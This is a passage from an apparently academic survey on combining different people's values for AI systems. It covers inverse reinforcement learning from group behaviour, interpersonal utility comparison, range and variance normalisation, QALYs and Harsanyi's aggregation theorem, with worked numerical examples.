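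White participants gave away an average of 0.14 onions per soup they delivered, and Latino participants gave away 0.24. The researchers extracted 2,958 recordings of participants carrying an onion, either to their own pot or to the shared counter. They then used a maximum-entropy IRL algorithm to fit a reward function to each group's recordings. For comparison, they also fitted one to recordings in which players always shared and another to recordings in which players never did.

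Each reward function was a small neural network whose inputs described the state of the game, such as the chef's position and whether the other chef had an onion. Both groups placed a high value on onions in their own pot. With that value scaled to 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.08 in the White group's function and 0.27 in the Latino group's. Because of this scaling, we can't tell whether the Latino participants cared more about the other chef or less about their own soup.

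Oliveira and colleagues next tested whether the functions carried over to new situations. They rearranged the kitchen in six ways, which made helping quicker than cooking in some layouts and slower in others. To compare the functions, they divided the average reward per step for delivering an onion to the other chef by the average for delivering it to one's own pot. With no further training, the ratio was higher for the Latino group's function in all six layouts.

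A further test replaced onions with money. At each of 100 steps, an AI agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents had unpredictable expenses. The first received a larger salary and lost a point of reward whenever its savings ran out. The researchers replaced "the other chef has an onion" by hand with "the other agent has money" and kept the rewards of 0.08 and 0.27. The agent with the Latino group's reward gave more often.

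This shows that a reward function can guide behaviour in a new task, which a record of kitchen movements could not. But no humans played the donation game, so we don't know whether the participants' values carry over to it. An agent with a larger reward for others having money will tend to give more away, whether or not the people it learned from would. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this with people, and mention that Maasai men played a trust game differently when researchers framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

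The two functions are also averages over groups whose members differed widely. The standard deviation of onions given per soup was 0.21 among White participants and 0.28 among Latino participants, while the group averages differed by only 0.10. Group membership therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained 8%.

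Nobody can give away fewer than zero onions, so standard deviations larger than the averages mean that the distribution is lopsided, with some people giving far more than average. A function fitted to the whole group may therefore describe a moderately generous person who is unlike most of its members. Cara might be Latino and never share, while Ben is White and shares constantly. A system that assigned each of them their group's function would misjudge both and wrongly predict that Cara shares more than Ben.

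The gap may be weak evidence of a difference in stable values. Gender made twice as much difference as group did, and 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants, though the group difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for gender. When participants played the same position again in the third round, the groups no longer differed significantly. Between those rounds, the computer had helped half of the participants, and those participants then gave away about twice as many onions as they had in the first round. Participants also received the same pay whatever they did, so they gave up only points by being generous.

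### Differences as noise around a shared function

Averaging people's behaviour makes more sense if they have the same values underneath and the differences between them are errors. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, work out what an algorithm could learn from such people. They assume that

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

where wᵢ lists the weights that person i gives to each feature, w* lists the weights that everyone shares, and ηᵢ is a random disturbance drawn from the same distribution for each person. Everyone acts perfectly on their own weights. The errors are therefore in what people value, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model they are in how people choose.

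The paper motivates this with an analogy that Rawls drew from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Fluent speakers know the grammar of their language but make mistakes because of distraction and limited memory. Similarly, people may share a set of moral rules but follow them imperfectly.

Noothigattu and colleagues study IRL algorithms that match the average features of everyone's behaviour, such as the maximum-entropy method. Judged by the shared weights, the resulting policy is about as good as copying a randomly chosen person. This is close to the best possible policy if each person's weights differ only slightly from the shared ones, but it can still fall short of the best however many people the algorithm observes.

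To see why, suppose a city can choose between three plans, which score as follows for parks and buses:

| Plan | Parks | Buses | Value with shared weights (1, 1) | Value to Ann (1.5, 0.5) | Value to Ben (0.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Parks first | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Buses first | −1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

If half the city is like Ann and half is like Ben, half choose parks, half choose buses, and nobody chooses the balanced plan, although it is the best by the weights they supposedly share. Their choices therefore average 0.5 on each feature. An algorithm that reproduces these averages gets a value of 1 by the shared weights, while the balanced plan would give 2.

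Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can work out the shared weights from the pattern of choices. They did so after spending "significant effort trying to prove the opposite". Two different sets of shared weights, with different best policies, can produce exactly the same mix of behaviour, so even an unlimited number of observations would not show which set is true.

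One-off choices like the city's are easier when the disturbances are normally distributed. For these, the paper gives an algorithm that searches for the shared weights most likely to have produced the observed split. In simulations with 500 people and options much like the three plans, it usually found the best option, even when hardly anyone had chosen it and picking the most popular option therefore failed. The algorithm became unreliable when the disturbances were very large, and it needs a correct model of how they are distributed.

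The equation by itself rules out little, because any population has average weights and we can always call a person's difference from the average a disturbance. Suppose half of a city's residents want it to grow, with a weight of 1 on growth, and half want it not to, with a weight of −1. The average is 0, so the "shared" function gives growth no weight, although none of the residents is indifferent to it. Nothing in their behaviour shows that indifference is correct and they are all mistaken. Treating their differences as noise is a normative assumption, like the assumptions needed to separate a person's values from their irrationality.

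The assumption is more plausible in domains where people differ mainly in how much they care about something than in domains where they disagree about whether it is good or bad. An average function might represent the kidney study participants fairly well, since models of two different people agreed almost as often as models of the same person from different sessions. The Moral Machine's clusters fit the assumption less well, because independent errors wouldn't make people in one part of the world lean the same way.

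Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that if people's reward functions diverge wildly, the combined policy may not be coherent. They also warn that if a group's values don't centre on a reasonable moral system, an algorithm that learns from the group may behave badly. More data would not fix this, because it would only bring the algorithm closer to the group's actual values.

The equation also assumes that everyone's weights are in the same units. If all of Ben's weights were ten times as large, he would make the same choices, but the supposedly shared function would favour the bus plan.

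## Putting different people's values on one scale

Ben's choices can't reveal the size of his units, because each choice compares one of his own gaps in value with another. A sum compares his gaps with Ann's. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, writes the missing comparison as a ratio:

[uᵢ(x₁) − uᵢ(y₁)] / [uⱼ(x₂) − uⱼ(y₂)] = λ

When person i moves from y₁ to x₁ and person j moves from y₂ to x₂, λ is the ratio of i's gain to j's. Rescaling only one person's value function changes λ but none of that person's choices, so the ratio is meaningless unless something other than choices fixes the units.

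Adding up people's utilities requires comparing how much each person gains, not just who is better off. We may be sure that Ann is worse off than Ben and still not know which of them would gain more from a new bus route. Knowing who is better off would, however, be enough to escape Arrow's theorem.

### Robbins's scepticism

The economist Lionel Robbins thought that no evidence could support these comparisons. In a 1932 passage that List quotes, he argued that introspection shows each of us only our own mind, so "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". William Stanley Jevons had similarly argued that if one person were a thousand times more sensitive than another to every pleasure and pain, we could never discover it, because the difference would not change how that person weighed one pleasure against another.

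Many economists followed Robbins. According to *Values in Economic Science*, one of the central innovations of the New Welfare Economics, which emerged in 1939, was to do without interpersonal comparisons. Economists could still apply the Pareto condition, but it doesn't rank two plans when people disagree about which is better.

Robbins was less radical than this suggests. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he set out to show that his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod had very little practical importance. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) quotes his view that the assumption that people have equal capacity for satisfaction rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". On this view, an economist may recommend taxing the rich to help the poor, but can't claim that economics proves the recommendation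 right.

### Extended preferences

John Harsanyi tried to derive these comparisons from *extended preferences*, which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another situation, with that person's tastes. V(Ann, Cardiff) is the value that Cara, an outside judge, gives to being Ann on holiday in Cardiff. Cara has to respect Ann's own preferences, so if Ann prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, Cara ranks being Ann in Cardiff above being Ann in Amsterdam, whatever Cara herself thinks of Cardiff.

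To compare gains, we offer Cara two lotteries. In one she has an even chance of being Ann or Ben, with both of them in Cardiff. In the other she has the same chances, but both of them are in Amsterdam. She prefers the first exactly when

V(Ann, Cardiff) − V(Ann, Amsterdam) > V(Ben, Amsterdam) − V(Ben, Cardiff)

so her choice shows whether she thinks Ann gains more from Cardiff than Ben loses. If her four values, in the order of the formula, are 10, 4, 9 and 6, then Ann gains 6 and Ben loses 3. The gap between best and worst, which was 1 for each of them on their original scales, is twice as large for Ann.

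Another judge might give different values, and then each judge would have a different merged function. Harsanyi replied that tastes have causes. Cara would have Ann's tastes if she had Ann's body and upbringing, so once we describe all the causes, the laws of psychology should give everyone the same V.

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, objects that these are the wrong laws. They connect causes with preferences, so they might explain why Ann prefers Cardiff. To compare her with other people, we would need laws that connect her preferences with some common measure of how well the world satisfies them. Cara's actual preferences can't replace such laws. She might prefer to be Ben because his life is nobler, even if he is worse off. If she prefers to be Ann because she thinks Ann is better off, she has already made the comparison that her preference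 was supposed to provide.

### Shared signs of feeling

People often compare one person's gains with another's losses in everyday life. For example, a host might take Marmite off the menu because one guest finds it revolting and another only quite likes it, judging this from their faces, tone of voice and what they say. List asks what we could learn from ideal evidence of this kind, including heartbeats and neural activity.

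Suppose a scanner gives the same reading when Ann gets a concert ticket as when Ben gets one. They may be equally pleased, or Ben may feel everything a thousand times more intensely, with a thousand times as much feeling needed to produce the same reading in him. Both hypotheses fit every reading we could take. List calls such comparisons *underdetermined*, meaning that they are consistent with the evidence but don't follow from it. If there is also no fact about which hypothesis is true, they are *indeterminate*.

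List argues that comparison is still possible, by analogy with the philosopher W. V. Quine's work on translation. A linguist who hears "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit runs past will translate it as "rabbit", although "undetached rabbit part" fits the same evidence. Translators settle such cases by convention. Similarly, if we assume that equal readings mean equal feelings, we can use the readings to compare people's feelings. The correction for how people use rating scales makes a similar assumption, that everyone should give a circle of a given darkness the same rating.

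This approach suits a utilitarian who wants to add up experiences, the only kind of utility List considers. It is less useful when value functions represent preferences, because people also want things they will never experience, such as a good life for their grandchildren after their own death.

### Range and variance normalisation

Normalisation avoids comparing feelings by fixing the units with a rule. Range normalisation rescales each person's function so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1:

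Φᵢ(x) = [uᵢ(x) − min uᵢ] / [max uᵢ − min uᵢ]

Adding up these normalised functions gives the rule that Dhillon and Mertens (1999) named in the title of their paper, *Relative Utilitarianism*. The normalisation is older. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan in 1951.

Variance normalisation divides each person's function by its standard deviation over the n options:

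zᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) / σᵢ, where σᵢ² = (1/n) Σ [uᵢ(x) − mean of uᵢ]²

If we multiply Ben's function by ten, his range and his standard deviation also grow tenfold, so either rule cancels the change. The two rules can still choose different options. Suppose Ann and Ben value four plans as follows:

| Plan | Ann | Ben | Sum after range normalisation | Sum after dividing by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
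| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.35 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both functions run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation doesn't change them and B wins. Two of Ben's values are at 0 and two are at 1, which gives him a standard deviation of 0.5. Ann's is 0.43, because three of her four values are close together. Dividing each function by its standard deviation gives Ann's about 17% more weight than Ben's. A needs only about 5% more to beat B, so A wins. The measured values are the same in both calculations, but a system that maximised the sum would pursue a different goal in each.

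### The axioms for range normalisation

Dhillon and Mertens derive range normalisation from weakened versions of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. One of Arrow's conditions, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, makes the merged ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. They argue that this condition must be dropped if comparisons between people are to come from preferences alone. To find out whether Ann prefers A to B more strongly than Ben prefers B to A, we have to see how each ranks A and B against other options.

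Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give simpler axioms. They imagine a planner who satisfies the Pareto condition and the axioms of expected utility. Suppose the planner can raise the chance of Ann's favourite outcome by one percentage point, at the expense of her least favourite. How many points of Ben's chance of his own favourite would the planner give up in return? Börgers and Choo place three requirements on this exchange rate:

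- Separability: it depends only on Ann's and Ben's preferences, not on anyone else's.
- Invariance: it doesn't change when people change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the other options.
- Anonymity: it doesn't depend on who has which preferences.

They prove that the rate must then be one to one, which gives range normalisation. (The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people.)

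Variance normalisation violates invariance. In the table, B is redundant because Ann finds it as good as a 5% chance of A and a 95% chance of D, and Ben finds it as good as C. If Ann's value for B rose to 0.5, her range would stay the same, but her standard deviation would fall slightly and she would get more weight. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether we accept invariance. It isn't obvious that we should, because Ann's opinion of B is part of what she values, even if a lottery could replace B.

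Karni and Weymark add a single axiom of impartiality to Harsanyi's axioms. If Ann prefers one lottery to another exactly as strongly as Ben prefers the second to the first, and everyone else is indifferent, the two lotteries must tie in the merged ranking. They measure strength of preference on the 0-to-1 scale, and say that comparing people on this scale is a normative assumption. If they had measured strength in standard deviations, the same proof would have led to variance normalisation.

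### The axioms for variance normalisation

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, starts from the idea that every value function should have equal influence. The paper is mainly about how someone unsure which moral theory is true can weigh the theories fairly, but the same mathematics applies to people's values.

Adding a constant function, which gives every option the same number, does not change which option has the highest total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest constant function. With four plans, each person's function is a point in four-dimensional space, and the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of that person's four values. Giving everyone equal influence then means scaling their functions to the same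 variance. But if distance is defined as the largest difference on any single plan, the same argument supports range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the straight-line distance but admit that it is not obviously correct.

They also use voting power to argue for variance normalisation. Suppose we give Ben's function a tiny amount of extra weight without knowing what the other functions are. This may change which option wins, and the change may matter a little or a lot to Ben. Under some assumptions about ignorance, variance normalisation is the only rule that gives everyone the same expected benefit from extra weight. If we equalise only the chance of changing the result, we get a different rule, based on the average difference between two options.

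Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance normalisation because both arguments lead to it in what they consider the arguments' most natural form. But *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by someone who worked with them on the problem, concludes that the work failed in a certain sense.

### The effect of other options

Range normalisation depends entirely on the most extreme options. Suppose someone adds a plan E, which Ann values at 0 and Ben at −1. Nobody would choose it, but it doubles Ben's range, so the gap between A and B shrinks to 0.5 for him. A now scores 1.5 and B still scores 1.05, so the winner changes from B to A.

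This dependence also favours views that sort every outcome into acceptable or unacceptable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The worst outcome on the utilitarian theory is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad on the second theory as this outcome is on the first, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. A person who judges outcomes this way would have a similar advantage over one who makes finer distinctions.

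Variance normalisation is less sensitive to extremes but depends on how we count the options. If A comes in two colours that nobody cares about, and we list each colour as a separate plan, A's score falls to 2.07 and B's rises to 2.14, so B wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deal with this by giving each option a fixed weight, equal to the probability one would assign to facing it before knowing anything about the world. People would have to agree on these probabilities.

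They also recommend normalising over all possible decisions, instead of only the available options. Otherwise the merged choices can form a cycle. Suppose four people rank C above B above A, three rank A above C above B, and three rank B above A above C. When only two plans are available, each person's favourite gets the higher number and the gap is the same for everyone, so adding the numbers amounts to a majority vote. B then beats A by seven to three, C beats B by seven to three, and A beats C by six to four. Normalising once over all possible decisions prevents the cycle, but we would rarely know where a particular plan lies among everything a person might face.

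People can also exploit the rules by lying. In the original table, Ben could pretend not to care about C and report values of 0, 1, 0 and 0. His standard deviation would fall to 0.43 and B would score 2.43, enough to beat A. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every normalisation satisfying the Pareto condition is vulnerable to lying, unless it lets a single person decide everything.

### Hausman's objection

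Most defenders of range normalisation argue that it is fair. Hausman argues that anyone who thinks welfare is simply the satisfaction of preferences has to accept it, fair or not. If Ann and Ben are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other. If both are at the top, neither has anything left to want. To claim that Ben is worse off at the bottom than Ann, we would have to bring in something other than preferences, such as how he feels. Hausman's argument applies to a person's ranking of everything they can conceive of, not the options in one decision, and it works only if that ranking has a top and a bottom.

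Hausman then argues that the results are unacceptable. Suppose Ann and Ben lead equally pleasant lives, but Ann can imagine much greater bliss. Her life will rank lower on her scale than Ben's does on his, so the rule implies that she is worse off. Morality needs comparisons of welfare, and preference satisfaction gives only bad ones, so he concludes that welfare must be something else.

Weintraub, in a critical note of the same title, replies that Hausman fails to show that range normalisation is the only possible method. She adds that requiring a theory of welfare to allow ethically acceptable comparisons may rule out other plausible theories too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also reject the claim that there is only one method, and offer variance normalisation as a counterexample. But in the example, dividing by the standard deviation puts Ann's best plan 2.35 above her worst and Ben's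 only 2 above his. Hausman would object that if both have everything they want, there is nothing Ann has more of.

His objection is strongest against someone who claims that the normalised numbers measure how well off people are. A group could adopt a normalisation rule as a fair way to reach agreement, without claiming that equal numbers mean equal welfare. It would then have to defend the rule as a procedure, as people defend one person, one vote.

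### Quality-adjusted life years

Health agencies already use a scale of this kind. A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a number for its quality, where full health counts as 1 and death as 0. A treatment that raises ten patients from 0.7 to 0.9 for five years produces 10 QALYs, the same as if one person gained ten years in full health. Agencies such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence compare the QALYs a treatment produces with its cost.

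The numbers often come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes health in five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels for each dimension, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible health states.

Researchers ask members of the public to value some of these states in a *time trade-off*. An interviewer asks Ann to imagine ten years with severe pain, followed by death, and offers her a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until Ann finds the two lives equally good. If this happens at seven years, the state gets a value of 7/10 = 0.7. For states that seem worse than death, a newer version of the method adds ten years of full health before the ten bad years. If Ann finds these twenty years only as good as four years in full health, the state gets (4 −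 10)/10 = −0.6. Researchers then fit a model to the average answers to give every state a value, which produces a national *value set*.

Countries' value sets differ considerably. These values come from the models in Dolan's *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States* (1997) for the United Kingdom and in *Estimating an EQ-5D Population Value Set* (2002), by Tsuchiya and colleagues, for Japan:

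| Health state | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme pain, no other problems | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Confined to bed, no other problems | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Worst level on all five dimensions | −0.59 | −0.11 |

Relieving a year of extreme pain is worth 0.74 QALYs with the British values and 0.35 with the Japanese ones. The order of extreme pain and confinement to bed also reverses, so an agency that could afford to cure only one of them would cure pain in Britain and confinement to bed in Japan.

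Part of the difference may come from method, since the Japanese study was smaller and used a shorter procedure. The newer five-level EQ-5D has a common interview protocol, but the gaps between countries remain large. Its worst state has a value of about −0.03 in the Japanese set (Shiroiwa et al., 2016) and about −0.97 in the Irish set (Hobbins et al., 2018).

The time trade-off places each respondent's values on the common scale by a formula much like range normalisation:

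h(state) = [u(state) − u(dead)] / [u(full health) − u(dead)]

Its fixed points are death and full health instead of each person's own worst and best outcomes. This assumes the gap between death and full health is the same size for everyone. Suppose that on some true common scale, a year in full health is 10 better than death for Ann and 2 better for Ben, and that pain lowers the year's value by 3 for Ann and 0.6 for Ben. Both would rate a year with the pain at 0.7, although relieving Ann's would do five times as much good. An agency can reply that a healthy year should count equally whoever lives it. That is an ethical principle of the kind Robbins described, and the survey answers can't confirm it.

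Fixing two points doesn't give everyone equal influence on the average either. If Ann values the worst state at −1 and Ben values it at 0.5, her values cover four times as much of the scale as his. A respondent who refuses on religious grounds to give up any length of life values every state at 1, and so adds nothing to the case for treatments that improve quality of life.

The formula also assumes that ten years in a state are worth ten times as much as one. If Ann discounts the future at 5% a year, the last three years, which she gives up, matter less to her than the first three. Her indifference at seven years then implies a value of about 0.75, but the survey records 0.7, which overstates how bad the pain is for her.

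## Harsanyi's argument that a merged function must be a weighted sum

Health agencies add up QALYs and relative utilitarians add up normalised functions, but a group could combine its members' numbers in other ways, such as multiplying them or looking only at the lowest. Early utilitarians hardly defended addition. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects, but never said why. In 1955, John Harsanyi argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that anyone who accepts expected utility theory, and who is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, must add people's utilities.

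### The theorem

Take a set of lotteries that every person ranks, and a merged ranking of the same lotteries. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each person's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The merged ranking satisfies them too.
- *Pareto indifference*: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged ranking.

Choose any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function uᵢ for each person and any such function W for the merged ranking. Then there are weights wᵢ and a constant b such that

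W = Σ wᵢuᵢ + b

It is easy to check that every function of this form meets the conditions. The theorem says that no other function does.

### A proof for two people

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the theorem for two people sharing out fruit, and the same steps work for holidays. Suppose Ann and Ben now travel separately, and Cara, an outside judge, ranks the possible pairs of trips. Ann and Ben each value their worst trip at 0 and their best at 1. Let W(a, b) be Cara's value for a pair of trips worth a to Ann and b to Ben, with W(0, 0) = 0 and W(1, 1) = 1.

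1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann a trip worth a and Ben a trip worth b, and tails gives both of them their worst trips. In the second, heads gives only Ann her good trip, and tails gives only Ben his. Ann has an even chance of her good trip in both, and so does Ben. They are both indifferent, so Cara must be too. She values a lottery at its expected value, so ½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b), which simplifies to W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).
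2. Ann finds a trip worth a exactly as good as a lottery that gives her best trip with probability a and her worst trip otherwise. If Ben gets his worst trip either way, he is indifferent as well, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). By the same reasoning, W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1).
3. Together, these give W(a, b) = W(1, 0) × a + W(0, 1) × b, a weighted sum with weights W(1, 0) and W(0, 1).

Suppose Cara thinks that giving Ann her best trip and Ben his worst is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best for both and a 60% chance of the worst for both. Ann's weight is then 0.4, and Ben's must be 0.6 because W(1, 1) = 1. With both weights set, this one judgment determines all of Cara's others. As before, Ann likes Cardiff best, Ben likes Amsterdam best, and each values Bangkok at 0.75. Sending Ann to Cardiff and Ben to Bangkok is worth 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85, while sending Ann to Bangkok and Ben to Amsterdam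 is worth 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so Cara must prefer the second plan.

The first step is the most questionable. In the first coin toss, Ann and Ben do well or badly together, and in the second, exactly one of them is disappointed. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first toss, but Pareto indifference rules that out. Greaves notes that people who think equality is valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions on lotteries.

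The proof also assumes that any trip for Ann can be combined with any trip for Ben. Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983 that Harsanyi's own proof made a similar assumption without stating it. The theorem doesn't need this assumption, so it still holds when Ann and Ben have to travel together. We can plot each lottery as a point whose coordinates are Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. By Pareto indifference, lotteries at the same point have the same merged value. If we mix two lotteries, the mixture's point and merged value are averages of the original points and values, weighted by the same probabilities, so the merged value must be a linear function of the coordinates. *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* gives a geometric proof without the extra assumption.

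### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) treats this as an advantage: if everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the merged ranking can go against the sociopath. Stronger conditions remove this freedom:

| Condition | Requirement | Weights |
|---|---|---|
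| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent, so is the merged ranking | Any sign |
| Pareto condition | If everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B | Can all be zero or more, with at least one positive |
| Strong Pareto | Pareto indifference; also, if someone prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, A ranks above B | Can all be positive |

(The second row assumes that there is at least one pair of lotteries on which everyone has the same strict preference.)

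Without these stronger conditions, the theorem may rule out nothing. Suppose Ann and Ben must travel together again, and Cara values Cardiff and Amsterdam at 1 and Bangkok at 0. Her function is −2 times Ann's, minus 2 times Ben's, plus 3, so it has the form that the theorem requires. So does every other function over these three destinations. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) shows that every function has this form whenever people's preferences are diverse enough. Strong Pareto does exclude Cara's function, because Ann and Ben both prefer Bangkok to a coin toss between the other two places and she doesn't.

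Once we have chosen the utility functions, the weights are unique only if nobody's function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, include this in their statement of the theorem. Suppose Ann and Ben both value Bangkok at 0.5, so that Ben's function is 1 minus Ann's, and suppose Cara's function is the same as Ann's. We can write it in at least three ways:

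W = u_Ann = 2u_Ann + u_Ben − 1 = ½u_Ann − ½u_Ben + ½

Cara's ranking is the same whether she ignores Ben, gives him half as much weight as Ann, or counts his wishes against him.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that as a judge's violations of the Pareto condition become small, the merged function approaches a weighted sum.

### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Amartya Sen accepted the theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up welfare, whereas Harsanyi adds up numbers that represent choices between lotteries. In a 1977 passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, Sen complained that the theorem gives "only linearity".

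For example, suppose that we can measure welfare independently, and that everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. Ann prefers 25 units of welfare for certain (utility 5) to a coin toss between 64 and 0 (expected utility 4), although the toss gives her 32 on average. With equal weights, the merged function ranks 25 units each for Ann and Ben (5 + 5 = 10) above 64 for one and 0 for the other (8 + 0 = 8). A utilitarian would choose the second, because total welfare is 64 instead of 50. The merged function is *prioritarian*, meaning that a gain in welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress that the more cautious people are about their own welfare, the more the merged function favours the worse off.

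The economist John Weymark developed the objection in 1991, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. Expected utility is a convenient way to represent preferences, but other numbers can represent the same preferences. If we square Ann's and Ben's utilities, each person's ranking of lotteries stays the same, but the merged function becomes a weighted sum of the square roots of the new numbers. On this view, the plain sum results from our choice of numbers and has no ethical significance.

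John Broome's reply uses *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives at least as much expected welfare. If this is true, utility is a positive affine transformation of welfare, and Harsanyi's sum is a weighted sum of welfare. Broome grants that the hypothesis looks implausible, since it implies that the toss between 64 and 0 is better for Ann than a certain 25. But he doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of *how much* better one thing is than another, so we can use lotteries to define it. On this definition, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on Ann's scale if it is as good for her as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.

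In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he still did not think their proposal made the normative case for utilitarianism.

Greaves argues that the dispute is mostly about words. Suppose people moving cubic boxes ask whether a box twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. They can't answer until they decide whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. She thinks "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. Harsanyi picked one of its possible meanings and proved that, given his premises, weighted utilitarianism is true in that sense. Well-being could instead be defined by the number of distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness, or by the rate at which certain neurons fire.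 But nothing guarantees that twice as many steps or firings matter twice as much to a person, whereas a scale based on lotteries reflects how much each change matters.

Greaves accepts that Sen would be right if welfare had a definite scale of its own, as some hedonists believe. Fleurbaey and Mongin have an answer even for them. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare and wants to rank lotteries too, in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Ranking lotteries by expected total welfare would give Ann the coin toss over the 25 units even when nobody else is affected, against her own preference. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if people's situations vary enough, no other method works either unless utility is already a positive affine transformation of welfare. A hedonist who thinks that Ann's caution is reasonable must therefore give up one of Harsanyi's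 conditions. (Greaves rejects this defence, because it presupposes the independent scale of welfare whose existence she doubts.)

The objection is less damaging if the aim is to merge people's preferences. Under the theorem, the merged function must still be a weighted sum, whether or not we call it utilitarian. But then Ann's attitude to gambles affects how much her gains count against Ben's, and someone who cares about welfare in Sen's sense may see no reason why it should.

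### A coin toss for the kidney

In 1967 Peter Diamond attacked the second condition, that the merged ranking must satisfy the axioms. Suppose there is one kidney, and both Ann and Ben need it. Each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it, and their weights are equal. Segal, in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, sets out a case of this kind:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected sum |
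|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets it | Ann gets it | 1 |
| Give it to Ben | Ben gets it | Ben gets it | 1 |
| Toss a coin | Ann gets it | Ben gets it | 1 |

The merged function is indifferent between the three policies. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a "fair shake" (quoted in *Fairness and risk attitudes*). But the coin toss leads to a different outcome from giving the kidney to Ann only if the coin lands tails, and the two outcomes are equally good. Independence therefore implies that the two policies are equally good too. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with independence.

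Harsanyi defended the axioms in a 1975 article, arguing that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality". On this view, independence applies to choices made for other people just as it does to choices made for oneself, so Diamond's intuition must be rejected.

One argument for Harsanyi is that Diamond's preference seems self-defeating. Suppose Cara prefers tossing the coin to giving the kidney to Ann. She tosses it and it lands heads. She can give the kidney to Ann or toss again, and by her own ranking she should toss again. The same is true after every toss, so nobody ever gets the kidney.

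Cara could reply that Ben has now had his chance, so giving Ann the kidney is no longer unfair. "Ann gets it after a toss" is then a different outcome from "Ann gets it outright", which removes the conflict with independence. If being passed over without a chance makes Ben worse off by 0.2, giving Ann the kidney outright is worth 0.8 and tossing the coin is worth 1, so the weighted sum ranks the toss higher, as Diamond does.

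Redescribing the outcomes in this way passes the test that Broome applied to Maurice's holidays, because it is reasonable to mind unfair treatment. It still creates two problems for the theorem. The first is that Harsanyi's conditions cover every lottery over the outcomes, including one that gives "Ann gets it after a fair toss" for certain. Ann, Ben and Cara would all have to rank this lottery, even though it is impossible because a fair toss might have favoured Ben.

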